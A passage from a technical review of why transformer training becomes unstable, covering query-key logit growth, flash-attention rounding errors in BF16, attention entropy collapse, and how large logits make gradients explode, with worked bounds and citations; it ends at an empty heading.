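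However, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that Muon regularised the singular values of the query and key matrices in a 0.5-billion-parameter model, while AdamW did not. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported stable logits in a 160-million-parameter model trained with Muon.

Weight decay may account for part of the difference, but it limits the norms only loosely. With a decay of 0.1 and updates of norm 5.5, decay cancels growth once a matrix's spectral norm reaches 55. Query and key matrices with that norm would allow logits of nearly 300,000 in a model with the Merck dimensions.

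To find which part of the matrix grows, Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, wrote the squared spectral norm as the product of the squared length of the longest row and a measure of how much the rows align. In a 500-million-weight model, the longest row and the spectral norm rose together, while the alignment measure rose only briefly at the start. When they froze the row lengths at their initial values, the steady growth disappeared.

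This locates the growth in the lengths of the weight matrix's rows, each of which produces one entry of the layer's output. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because fixing the length of every row also fixes the sum of all the squared weights, which would suppress growth from almost any source.

Large logits can also occur without Muon, since Su found them in DeepSeek-V3, a large language model trained with Adam. Adam may resemble Muon more than Su assumes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) points out that a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient follows exactly the same path as an idealised Muon in one simple linear network.

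### Concentration in a few directions

Qi and colleagues studied the product of the query and key matrices, which turns a pair of token vectors directly into a logit:

zᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √dₕ

The product has at most dₕ singular values above zero. To see how unevenly they share its strength, Qi and colleagues computed the share of the s largest:

SEC(s) = (σ₁² + … + σₛ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ²_dₕ)

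A vision transformer with 86 million weights failed to train without learning-rate warm-up. The largest singular value of the product of its query and key weight matrices rose slowly at first, then shot up to about 200,000 as the loss diverged. In the heads examined, fewer than 10 of the 64 directions accounted for nearly all of the product's magnitude, whereas in a model that trained successfully it was spread across all 64.

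One proposed explanation for why the product of the query and key weight matrices concentrates in a few directions is a feedback loop. The gradient for this product combines the vectors of tokens that attend to each other. If the tokens in a layer have become similar, these contributions nearly all point the same way, so each update strengthens the same few directions. Attention then concentrates on a few tokens and copies their values to many positions, which makes the tokens in the next layer even more similar.

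Concentrating the singular values in one direction can't by itself make logits grow by orders of magnitude. With 64 singular values and a fixed sum of squares, it raises the largest singular value by at most a factor of eight, so the sum of squares also has to grow.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the concentration caused the crash or resulted from it, because the successful runs had a long warm-up and the failed run had none. Qi and colleagues trained without warm-up by limiting how fast each matrix's spectral norm could change, but that limit restrains all rapid growth, whether concentrated or not.

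### Feedback between queries and keys

Queries and keys may also make each other grow. If rᵢⱼ is the effect of a logit on the loss, divided by √dₕ, then the gradients are

∂L/∂qᵢ = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ kⱼ

∂L/∂kⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢⱼ qᵢ

The gradient for a query is a weighted sum of keys, and the gradient for a key is a weighted sum of queries. *QUEST* argues that longer keys therefore lengthen the queries that attend to them, which in turn lengthen the keys. Tokens that already receive most of the attention dominate the sums, so the loop keeps favouring them. Qi and colleagues derive a similar dependence between the query and key weight matrices.

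Under plain gradient descent, such a loop could cause exponential growth. Suppose a query and a key are single numbers that both start at 1, and each step increases each number by 1% of the other. After 1,000 steps, their product exceeds 400 million. AdamW largely cancels this effect because it divides each gradient by its recent size. If each number instead rose by a fixed 0.01 per step, the product after 1,000 steps would be 121. Feedback can still affect the direction of AdamW's updates, and it can also affect their size when gradients grow faster than AdamW's running means can follow.

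Some evidence for the loop comes from a vision transformer that diverged with standard attention. Its query norms and max logits grew under standard attention but stayed stable with *QUEST*, which fixes the length of the keys and leaves the queries free. If queries grew only because of the optimiser, fixing the keys should not have stopped them. However, *QUEST* also drops the usual division by √dₕ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feedback.

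The loop is supposed to lengthen the keys of particular tokens, but keys much longer than average are rare in models that trained successfully. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) examined 5,888 heads from 16 models and found that in 99.8% of the heads, the largest squared key norm in a sequence was no more than five times the average. None of the models had more than about 7 billion weights, and the survey does not cover failed runs.

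### Rounding errors in flash attention

Low-precision arithmetic can also enlarge the weights. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with the same width and number of layers and heads as Merck's. They used BF16 and flash attention, GPU code that computes attention in blocks to avoid storing the full table of logits. The loss exploded after several thousand steps, even though they clipped the gradient at a norm of 1. They then replayed the same batches in the same order, changing one part of the calculation at a time.

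They traced the failure to a rounding error that repeatedly went in the same direction:

1. To avoid overflow, the code subtracts the largest logit in a row from all the logits before it takes exponentials. The token with the largest logit then has a provisional weight of exactly 1. If several tokens tie for the largest logit, they all do.
2. Multiplying a value by 1 leaves it unchanged. Adding two such values with the same sign can take more digits than BF16 has, and small contributions from other tokens push borderline cases away from zero. In one example, −2.4071 and −2.2969 should add up to −4.7040, but BF16 gives −4.7188.
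3. In the affected entries, most of the values were negative, so the output was repeatedly too low. The gradient for those entries was usually negative too, which gave the resulting error the same sign each time.
4. This error multiplies a matrix in the gradient for W_Q, and that matrix looked much the same across tokens and training steps. The errors therefore added up in one direction and raised the spectral norm of W_Q.

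The failure began in a single layer, and computing the attention output in 32 bits for six of that layer's 12 heads was enough to keep training stable. Qiu and Yao then changed the constant that the code subtracts when logits tie, so that no provisional weight is exactly 1. This change leaves the attention weights the same in exact arithmetic, and with it the model trained for 600,000 steps under both AdamW and Muon.

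The last change affects only rounding, so it is strong evidence that rounding caused this failure. Qiu and Yao caution that they analysed one failure case in GPT-2 and other architectures and number formats need further study.

### Growth that lowers the loss

Some growth is useful to the model. Suppose a head has to attend to one token among 8,192 and gives all the others the same logit. That token needs a logit about 9 higher than the others to receive half the attention, and about 13.6 higher to receive 99%. With 512 tokens, the gaps are 6.2 and 10.8. A model can widen these gaps by increasing its query and key norms.

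*QUEST* shows this kind of growth in a small experiment. A one-layer transformer had to find the unusual vector in a sequence and read off an answer stored with it. In about half the training examples, the vector also resembled a fixed pattern, which made it easier to find. The models that failed had often learned only this shortcut. The keys of tokens with the pattern grew longer during training, while the keys of the other answer tokens looked no different from those of the remaining tokens.

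The keys also grew when the researchers normalised the queries, so their growth did not depend on longer queries. This growth did not always help the model. Long keys reduced the loss on half the examples but left the model unable to solve the others, and its accuracy on new data was only 20% to 40%.

Large logits also occur in models that work well. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured a max logit of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and logits above 100 in 26 to 28 heads. These heads direct much of their attention to a few fixed tokens (attention sinks), and their large logits come from the learned biases that the model adds to its queries and keys. Large weight matrices are therefore not the only source of large logits.

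The most extreme growth is hard to explain by the usefulness of large logits. Among 8,192 tokens, one whose logit is 20 above the rest already gets nearly all the attention, so logits of 10,000 bring little further benefit. Su held the max logit to about 30 in small models and found no substantial loss of performance, which suggests that those models didn't need larger logits.

### Compatible and conflicting explanations

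Most of these causes can operate together. A useful token or a large optimiser update can start the growth, and feedback can then direct further updates to the same tokens. Because the logits depend quadratically on the weights, they grow faster than the weights do. Rounding errors can add to the growth at any point.

If rounding alone caused the growth, it should stop in 32-bit arithmetic. In Hajra's 32-bit experiments, logits still grew on long sequences, although training remained stable. Rounding may therefore cause the growth in some models, such as Qiu and Yao's, and only make it dangerous in others.

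The concentration explanation is harder to reconcile with results from Muon. Wang and colleagues found that Muon produces more even singular values than Adam. If concentrated singular values were the main cause of exploding logits, Muon should make them less common, but Su observed that they were more common with Muon in large models. Both findings could fit the explanation if singular values become concentrated in a few heads while staying even across the matrices as a whole. Researchers could check this by tracking the singular values of each head's query-key product in a large Muon run, starting before its logits explode.

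The explanations also predict different outcomes when only the keys have a fixed length. If the optimiser enlarges every matrix regardless of its role, the queries should keep growing and the logits rise in proportion to the query weights rather than to their square. If feedback drives the growth, the queries should level off too. The stable query norms in *QUEST* favour the feedback explanation, but a clean test would fix the length of the keys without changing the scale of the logits.

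## Softmax saturation and the collapse of attention entropy

Queries and keys with larger norms make the logits larger, but softmax depends only on the differences between the logits in a row. In some models, part of each logit is the same across a row. For example, adding a learned bias b to every key adds qᵢ · b / √dₕ to every logit of query i. This doesn't change the attention weights unless the model also rotates its keys to encode their positions. A large max logit therefore does not prove that softmax is saturated.

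### The logit range needed for saturation

Suppose one token among N takes at least 1 − ε of the weight, and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest logits in the row. Each of the other N − 1 tokens has at least e⁻ᴿ times the top token's weight. Since the weights sum to 1, the top token's weight is at most 1 / (1 + (N − 1) e⁻ᴿ). Solving for R gives the smallest range that allows saturation:

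R ≥ ln( (N − 1)(1 − ε) / ε )

For 8,192 tokens and ε = 0.01, this is ln(8,191 × 99), or the 13.6 given earlier. The range grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, so 18.4 would be enough for a million tokens. The max logit in the Merck model's first layer was about 20 before training failed, which was already large enough to allow saturation.

A range of 13.6 does not guarantee saturation, because another token's logit may be close to the largest. For the top token to hold 99% of the weight, its logit must also be at least ln 99, or about 4.6, above the second largest.

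Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) show in *SSA* that a large enough gap between the largest logit and the rest guarantees saturation. If every other logit is at least δ below the largest, the top token's weight among N tokens is at least 1 / (1 + (N − 1) e^(−δ)). They suggest that a gap of about 4 brings this weight close to 1, but this is true only for short sequences. If every other logit is exactly 4 below the largest, the top token gets 85% of the weight among 11 tokens and less than 1% among 8,192.

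### Attention entropy

Entropy measures how widely a query spreads its attention:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

Attention entropy ranges from 0, when one token has all the weight, to ln N, when all N tokens have equal weight. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens. Multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by 10 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.0005. With 8,192 tokens, the maximum entropy is 9.01. In that case, a query that gives 99% of its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.15.

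Entropy collapse is a fall in attention entropy to pathologically low values across a head or layer. Averaging over heads can hide it. One collapsed head among 12 lowers the layer's mean entropy by at most a twelfth, which is easy to miss. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reasoning models, averages the attention weights over heads before computing the entropy, which can hide a collapse completely. For example, if two heads each attend to a single but different token, each has an entropy of zero, but their averaged weights have an entropy of ln 2. The study also divides the entropy by ln N, which makes it comparable between contexts of different lengths.

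### How low the entropy can fall

Zhai and colleagues proved a lower bound on entropy for query and key weights of a given size. Let s be the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ times the spectral norm of XXᵀ, where the rows of X are the token vectors. With β = exp(−s √(N / (N − 1))),

Hᵢ ≥ ln(1 + (N − 1)β) + s √(N(N − 1)) β / (1 + (N − 1)β)

The proof finds the row of logits with the lowest entropy for a given length. In that row, one logit stands above all the others, which are equal, and the gap is almost exactly s when the sequence is long. Once s is well above ln N, the bound shrinks roughly as N s e⁻ˢ. For 8,192 tokens it takes these values:

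| s | Lowest possible entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.0004 |

Steady growth in the weights can therefore permit a sudden collapse in attention entropy. Large weights make collapse possible without forcing it, because the bound is only a lower bound on entropy. For real models, that bound is extremely low. In a model with the Merck dimensions, layer normalisation gives each token vector a length of √768, so the spectral norm of XXᵀ is at least 768. With the usual division by √64, s is at least 96 times the spectral norm of W_K W_Qᵀ.

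If that norm is 1, the bound can't exceed about 10⁻³⁶, even though the logits between random tokens would have a standard deviation of at most 1 and attention would be close to uniform. The theorem explains why entropy can fall so fast, but it doesn't predict when a particular model will collapse.

### Sharp attention that helps or harms

Many tasks require low attention entropy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows a single-layer transformer as it learns a linear map. As the loss for one row of the map fell to zero, entropy fell in two of the model's eight heads, which had learned attention patterns that matched the row. When the researchers biased the logits towards the correct pattern, training converged in under 1,000 steps on a version of the task where the model had previously made almost no progress in 10,000.

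Sharp attention causes errors when it concentrates on the wrong token. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to detect whether every number in a sequence was positive, using numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When a test sequence contained the number 70, the attention layer gave nearly all its weight to that number, and the model classified the whole sequence as positive. Training had gone well, so saturation can cause wrong answers without making training unstable.

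### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

Rank collapse is a different failure, in which the vectors of all tokens become alike. Three extreme attention patterns show how it relates to entropy:

| Attention pattern | Entropy | Rank of the attention matrix | Output vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query attends equally to all tokens | ln N | 1 | All identical |
| Every query attends only to its own token | 0 | N | As varied as the values |
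| Every query attends to the same single token | 0 | 1 | All identical |

According to Zhai and colleagues, rank collapse makes gradients vanish, whereas entropy collapse keeps the attention matrix at high rank and tends to produce large gradients. The last pattern in the table shows that both failures can happen at once.

Qi and colleagues saw two low-entropy patterns in their experiments. In what they call benign collapse, the attention matrix was almost the identity, so each token received little more than its own value. The attention step then acted like a linear layer, and training continued normally. In malignant collapse, the attention matrix was both sparse and low-rank, and the model usually crashed. Entropy was close to zero in both cases, so low entropy alone does not make a run fail.

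Low-rank attention does not always make a model fail either. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct works well although some of its heads direct much of their attention to a few fixed tokens. The risk may depend on how many heads do this, or on whether other layers can keep the token representations distinct.

The scale of the initial weights can cause either kind of collapse before training starts. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) treat the random initial logits like energy levels in a model from statistical physics. For sequences of N unrelated tokens, in the limit of infinite N, attention changes abruptly when the standard deviation of the logits passes √(2 ln N). Below this threshold each query attends almost equally to all tokens, and above it a few randomly chosen tokens receive much of the weight. The threshold is about 4.2 for 8,192 tokens,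 though in finite sequences the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold.

Giorlandino and Goldt tested the theory on a dataset of short stories. A 60-layer model failed to train when its initial weights put it in either regime of collapse. It trained with small query and key weights and strong skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so keep the tokens distinct. In a one-layer model, large initial weights quickly drove the entropy close to zero, and the model learned poorly. The researchers attribute the poor learning to the very long training needed to escape the random initial pattern, which is a different problem from exploding gradients.

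*Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024) argues that reducing the spread of the eigenvalues of the query-key product, while holding their mean fixed, works against both entropy collapse and the loss of distinctions between tokens. Preventing both might seem contradictory, since keeping entropy high calls for even attention and keeping tokens distinct calls for selective attention.

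### Cutting the softmax temperature during training

Zhai and colleagues repeatedly saw entropy collapse and instability together. For example, when they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned vision transformer, attention entropy fell to near zero in all layers and training diverged. To test whether the collapse caused the instability, they induced collapse in models that were training normally.

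In one experiment, researchers trained a ViT-B/16 vision transformer for 100 epochs. In every layer they divided the attention logits by a temperature τ, initially 1. At the start of a chosen epoch they cut τ to 0.1, which multiplied every logit by 10 without changing the weights.

| Temperature | Epoch of the change | Entropy in the first layer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | Fell to near zero | Unstable |
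| 0.1 | 50 | Fell less, then rose again | Recovered, with lower accuracy |
| Below 0.15 | 10 | Fell sharply | Unstable |
| Above 0.16, below 1 | 10 | Fell moderately, then rose again | Recovered |
| 100 | 10 | Rose | Performance dropped, then recovered |

Raising the temperature to 100 tested whether any sudden change would do the same damage. It also hurt performance but did not make training unstable, so the direction of the change matters. The effect of timing is less clear, because the changes at epochs 10 and 20 fell within the learning-rate warm-up, and the description of the results lists epoch 20 among both the unstable runs and those that recovered.

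This is good evidence that abruptly sharpening attention can destabilise a model, but weaker evidence about entropy itself, because the temperature cut also changed the gradients. Dividing the logits by 0.1 puts an extra factor of 10 into the gradients of the queries and keys, although saturation can shrink those gradients. In an ordinary run, the logits grow over many steps, which gives the other weights time to adapt. Zhai and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether entropy collapse causes instability.

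### Loss curvature

They also measured the sharpness of the loss, which is the size of the largest eigenvalue, λ, of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Sharpness is the rate at which the gradient changes along the most curved direction.

A loss with a single weight θ shows why sharpness matters. If the loss is ½λθ², gradient descent multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ at every step. When λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away than it started. Averaging gradients over time, as AdamW does, raises the limit to

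λ = (2 + 2β₁) / ((1 − β₁) η)

which is 38/η for β₁ = 0.9. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the limit would be 380,000.

The sharpness passed this limit after the temperature cut at epoch 10, but not after the cut at epoch 50. That would explain why only the second model recovered. The learning rate may also have contributed, because it was still rising after epoch 10 and a higher learning rate lowers the limit.

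The comparison is only approximate. The formula assumes that AdamW's separate scaling of each weight is fixed, in which case stability depends on the Hessian after the same scaling. Zhai and colleagues, however, compared the limit with the unscaled Hessian. Crossing the limit is a sign of trouble, but it doesn't establish the exact point at which training should fail.

### Sensitivity to the spread of the logits

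Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trace the collapse to the spread of the logits in a row. If the logits are independent normal variables with variance σ², then for small σ² the expected entropy is about

H ≈ ln N − (N − 1)σ² / 2N

and for any σ² it changes at the rate

dH / dσ² = −(1 / 2σ²) × expected variance of the logits, weighted by attention

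The variance is always positive, so a wider spread always lowers the expected entropy. In a simulation with 200 tokens, where the maximum entropy is 5.3, they drew logits at four levels of spread:

| Standard deviation of the logits | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.012 |

Each value comes from a single random query. At a standard deviation of 8, the entropy depends mostly on the gap between the two largest logits, so another draw could give a much higher value.

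For comparison, the simulation included ReLU kernel attention, which sets the negative entries of each query and key to zero, takes the dot products and divides each by the sum of its row. Doubling every query doubles both the dot products and their sum, so the attention weights stay the same. Their entropy stayed at about 5.0 however widely the logits were spread.

Hong and Lee then trained three kinds of model, including a LLaMA language model with a billion weights and sequences of 768 tokens. They trained it for 10,000 steps with gradients clipped at a norm of 1. With softmax, entropy still fell gradually as the gradient norm rose, so clipping evidently did not prevent the collapse. The loss also ended higher than with a ReLU kernel or with normalised queries and keys. GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, showed a similar pattern.

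The third was a tiny model with five attention layers and no feed-forward layers, which represented each token with only three numbers. It was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in a sequence of 20 tokens. With softmax, the entropy fell to zero early in training, and at the same step the gradient norm exploded and the loss spiked. The collapse therefore does not require a large model or feed-forward layers.

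They trained this small model five times at each of 19 learning rates and computed its learning-rate sensitivity. The comparison included two more kernels and σReparam, Zhai and colleagues' method for controlling the spectral norm of the weights.

| Attention method | Entropy in the small model | Learning-rate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Collapsed | 2.30 |
| Softmax over nearby tokens only | Collapsed | 2.20 |
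| Softmax with σReparam | Collapsed | 2.18 |
| Sigmoid kernel | Stayed high | 1.97 |
| ELU+1 kernel | Stayed high | 1.95 |
| Softmax with normalised queries and keys | Stayed high | 1.14 |
| ReLU kernel | Stayed high | 1.03 |

The sigmoid kernel applies a sigmoid to the queries and keys before their dot product, unlike the sigmoid attention in the Merck test. The sigmoid and ELU+1 kernels both avoided collapse but were nearly as sensitive to the learning rate as softmax. Preventing collapse therefore seems to explain only a small part of the two best methods' advantage.

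Hong and Lee propose that collapse makes gradients explode by increasing the attention matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm rises from 1 for uniform attention to √N when every query attends to one token. In the small model, the norm grows by a factor of only about 4.5 in one layer, which is too little to explain an explosion on its own. The norm is also √N when every token attends to itself, which is harmless.

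### Changing entropy more gently

Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, used transformers to estimate the future reward of an action in reinforcement learning. On one group of simulated robot tasks, enlarging the network from 0.4 million to 26 million weights cut the success rate from 46% to 6%, and attention entropy fell as the network grew. Their method controls entropy throughout training instead of changing it abruptly.

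In one study, a term added to the loss steered each layer's attention entropy towards a target. With this term, the largest network performed 43% better than the smallest across 25 tasks. Removing only this term from the largest network caused a substantial drop in success. Maximizing entropy worked significantly worse than aiming for a target, so the benefit did not come from making attention as even as possible.

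This is the most direct evidence that low entropy itself does harm, because the added term acts on entropy without setting the size of the weights. But Dong and colleagues measured success rates, not exploding gradients. Their networks were also small and, unlike language models, learned from targets that shifted during training.

In language models, the timing of sharp attention affects the result even when training doesn't diverge. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer model with 270 million weights and, early in training, cut the learning rate of the query and key matrices in the upper half of the layers to a quarter. Attention in those layers became sharp 20% of the way through training instead of 3%. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, improved from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three runs. Halving the learning rate of the whole model raised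 perplexity to 31.42, so the gain did not come from slower learning in general. They argue that attention in the upper layers otherwise concentrates on particular tokens before the lower layers have learned stable features.

### Cause, symptom or warning sign

Training can be unstable without entropy collapse. Zhai and colleagues saw two separate problems in self-supervised training of vision transformers. The first began with large gradients in the early layers, and freezing the layer that embeds the image patches prevented it. In the second, which freezing did not prevent, the spectral norm of the attention weights grew, entropy collapsed and accuracy fell.

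The large logits in failing runs are also hard to reconcile with saturation as the sole trigger. A range of 14 is enough for saturation on 8,192 tokens, yet the runs in the studies of learning rates and noisy data diverged only in configurations whose max logits exceeded 1,800 to 10,000. When Wortsman and colleagues imposed a logit scale κ on a small model, its loss began to worsen only when κ reached about 1,000. Random logits on that scale would exceed the range needed for saturation hundreds of times over. Either the model learned well with saturated attention, or it adjusted the directions of its queries and keys to keep the gaps between logits small.

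Whether entropy collapse causes divergence therefore probably depends on the circumstances. The temperature experiments suggest that collapse is most dangerous when it is sudden and happens while the learning rate is still rising. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that it also matters whether the queries all collapse onto the same few tokens. A fall in entropy alone is an ambiguous warning sign, because it also accompanies successful learning. It is more worrying when the rank of the attention matrix also falls or the gradient norm starts to rise.

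## How large logits make gradients explode

In the failed runs, gradients exploded even though the softmax was saturated. A saturated softmax barely responds to small changes in its logits, so its derivatives are close to zero and by themselves would make gradients vanish. The gradients exploded because backpropagation also multiplies by other factors, including the queries and keys, whose growth had made the logits large.

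### The softmax Jacobian

Take one query with logits z₁, …, z_N and attention weights p₁, …, p_N. Raising one logit increases that token's exponential and also the sum that divides every weight. Differentiating gives

∂pⱼ/∂zⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

∂pⱼ/∂zₗ = −pⱼpₗ for l ≠ j

or, as a matrix,

J = diag(p) − ppᵀ

where diag(p) has the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token's weight changes at a rate of 0.665 × 0.335 ≈ 0.22 as its own logit rises. Multiplying the logits by 10 cuts that rate to about 0.00005. If one token has all the weight, every entry of the matrix is zero.

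Large logits cannot make the softmax Jacobian large. The absolute values in column j add up to 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which never exceeds 1/2. The matrix is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its rows. The spectral norm can't exceed the larger of the maximum absolute row and column sums, so it is also at most 1/2. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the 1/2 bound holds in all the usual vector norms and that no smaller constant works.

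Other papers have bounded the norm of the softmax Jacobian by 1, which is true but loose, or by 1/4, which is false. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) gives 1/4 for softmax at a temperature of 1. But if two tokens have equal logits, raising one logit by a small amount h and lowering the other by h changes each weight by about h/2, so the bound must be at least 1/2. The largest possible entry of the Jacobian is 1/4, but the norm can be twice that.

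The column sums also show how fast the derivatives shrink as the softmax saturates. If the top token has a weight of 1 − ε, with ε below 1/2, the norm of the softmax Jacobian is at most 2ε(1 − ε). With 8,192 tokens and a top logit 20 above all the others, the norm is at most 0.000034.

Yoshihara (2026) suggests in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* that this shrinkage helps explain instability. Yoshihara trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model with variants of Muon that keep the columns of each weight matrix at right angles. One also fixes the columns' lengths, while the other lets them grow. Both runs that let the attention columns grow became unstable, and the largest singular values of their attention matrices rose sharply. Letting only the feed-forward columns grow did no harm and gave the lowest loss of the five runs.

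Yoshihara proposes that growing singular values make the logits larger, which saturates the softmax and leaves its Jacobian near zero. That could stop a head from learning, but it can't by itself make a gradient norm explode. Yoshihara did not measure the logits or the gradients, so the runs don't show whether heads stopped learning or gradients exploded.

### The gradient for a query

Let uⱼ be the rate at which the loss changes with the attention weight pⱼ, and let ū be the average of these rates, weighted by attention. Passing them back through the Jacobian and then through the dot product gives

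∂L/∂q = (1/√dₕ) Σⱼ pⱼ(uⱼ − ū) kⱼ

In the gradient for the query, the factor pⱼ(uⱼ − ū) comes from the softmax Jacobian, and the key comes from the dot product. If all the keys were ten times longer and the attention weights stayed the same, this gradient would be ten times larger.

But longer keys also usually push softmax towards saturation, so whether the gradient for a particular query rises or falls depends on which effect is stronger.

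### Two keys near a tie

The competition is easiest to follow with two keys. The weight p on the first key depends only on the gap between the logits, t = q · (k₁ − k₂) / √dₕ, and its derivative is

∂p/∂q = p(1 − p)(k₁ − k₂) / √dₕ

Now suppose the difference between the keys becomes *a* times longer. For a query exactly at a tie, where sensitivity peaks, p(1 − p) is still 1/4, so the sensitivity rises by a factor of *a*. As the query moves away from the tie in either direction, p(1 − p) falls *a* times faster, so the sensitive region becomes *a* times narrower.

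In the numerical example below, the queries are spread evenly so that the original gap t runs from −10 to 10. Sensitivities are in units of the original key difference divided by √dₕ.

| Growth factor a | Sensitivity at the tie | Queries with at least half that sensitivity | Mean sensitivity | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 18% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.8% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
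| 100 | 25 | 0.18% | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.018% | 0.05 | 2.9 |

The mean stays the same because p still rises from 0 to 1 across the range, no matter how steeply, but the mean square grows in proportion to a. With a = 1,000, a sequence of 8,192 queries would contain only one or two near the tie, and they would supply nearly all of the gradient. The gradient would therefore be tiny in a batch without such a query and huge in a batch with several.

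This illustration is not based on measurements. Training may move queries away from ties, and a tie between two tokens with the same value has no effect on the loss.

The example also leaves the queries' lengths unchanged. If the lengths grow by a factor b, the queries spread over a wider range and fewer of them fall near the tie. The gradient's mean square then grows only as a/b, which is constant when queries and keys grow together. But the gradient passed back to the token's vector gains another factor of b from the query matrix, so its mean square grows as ab. In this simple model, the increase would be clearest in the gradients that reach earlier layers.

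Mudarisov and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the two largest logits are nearly equal and swap order. A change of order ε in the unscaled dot products shifts the attention weights by order ε/T, where T is the temperature. Lowering T has the same effect on the weights as scaling up every key vector.

The larger two logits are, the further apart they can be and still round to the same BF16 number, so rounding might keep the sensitive region from narrowing. The share of queries at a tie would then stop shrinking while the peak kept rising. This could help explain why Hajra's models diverged in BF16 but remained stable in 32-bit arithmetic. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't apply to software that keeps the logits in 32 bits.

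### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A function has a Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product attention as a whole has no such constant, even though softmax does.

Their proof is simplest when each token is a single number. Let the logit between tokens i and j be c xᵢxⱼ, where c is the product of the query and key weights, and let the values be the tokens themselves. If xᵢ = 0, all of its logits are zero, attention is uniform and the output fᵢ is the mean of all the tokens. At that point,

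∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = c × variance of the tokens + 1/N

Spreading the other tokens further apart increases the variance, and hence the derivative, without limit. For three tokens of 0, 100 and −100, with c = 1, the derivative at xᵢ = 0 is 6,667. It is that large only when xᵢ is close to 0. At xᵢ = 0.05, the logits with the other two tokens are 5 and −5, so the token at 100 has more than 99% of the weight and the variance is much smaller.

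Kim and colleagues warn that training could become unstable when some inputs are near zero and others are large. Layer normalisation removes most of that danger by limiting the length of the token vectors, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed weights. But the derivative is also proportional to c, so this constant can keep rising as the query and key matrices grow.

In this example, the derivative grows in proportion to the weights and to the square of the inputs. The proof does not show that it grows exponentially.

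### Sharp attention that remains sensitive

Attention can become much sharper before softmax loses its sensitivity. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derived an exact measure of this. If every logit may change by at most a tiny amount h, the largest possible total change in the attention weights is θh, where

θ = 4 × max over S of p(S)(1 − p(S))

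Here S is any group of tokens and p(S) is their combined weight. Raising the logits in S by h and lowering the rest by h widens the gap between the two groups by 2h, which moves a weight of 2h p(S)(1 − p(S)) into S. The total change is twice that, 4h p(S)(1 − p(S)), because the other tokens lose the weight that S gains. At a softmax temperature of τ, the sensitivity is θ/τ.

θ reaches its maximum of 1 whenever some group of tokens holds exactly half the weight. Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 are uneven, but they split into two halves, so θ is 1. Only a dominant token lowers it much. If the top token has 90% of the weight, θ is 0.36, and at 99% it is about 0.04.

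Emadi trained three 774-million-parameter pre-LN language models for 2,000 steps each and sampled attention from three layers. A long row of attention weights has too many possible groups to search, so Emadi computed a lower bound on θ from one well-chosen group.

| | Early in training | End of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy as a share of its maximum | 0.987 | 0.726 |
| Mean weight of the top token | 0.010 | 0.174 |
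| Median lower bound on θ | At least 0.995 | At least 0.995 |

The median lower bound stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer at every checkpoint, so at least half of the sampled queries were close to maximum sensitivity. A minority approached saturation. In the middle layer, the 5th percentile of the lower bound fell to between 0.26 and 0.58, depending on the seed, and the top tokens in those rows had up to about 90% of the weight.

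So softmax would have done little to offset longer keys for most queries in these models. The runs covered only 131 million tokens and did not diverge, so they don't show whether θ stays high once logits reach the thousands.

A high θ doesn't guarantee large gradients either. Emadi also trained three post-LN models, two of which stalled at a loss of about 7.67. Their attention was almost uniform and their lower bounds on θ were close to 1, but the gradient norms in the first 34 of their 36 layers were at most 0.000007.

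Emadi's bound on the sensitivity of the whole attention step shows what else matters. One part comes from changes in the values and the other from changes in the attention weights. For a single head, leaving out the output matrix, the bound is

‖W_V‖ + θ × (2B² / √dₕ) ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ ‖W_V‖

where B is the length of the longest token vector and θ is the largest value for any query in the head. With the Merck model's dimensions and a normalisation gain of 1, B² is 768 and the factor in brackets is 192. If θ stays the same, the second part has the same quadratic dependence on the query and key weights as the logits.

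### The claim of exponential sensitivity

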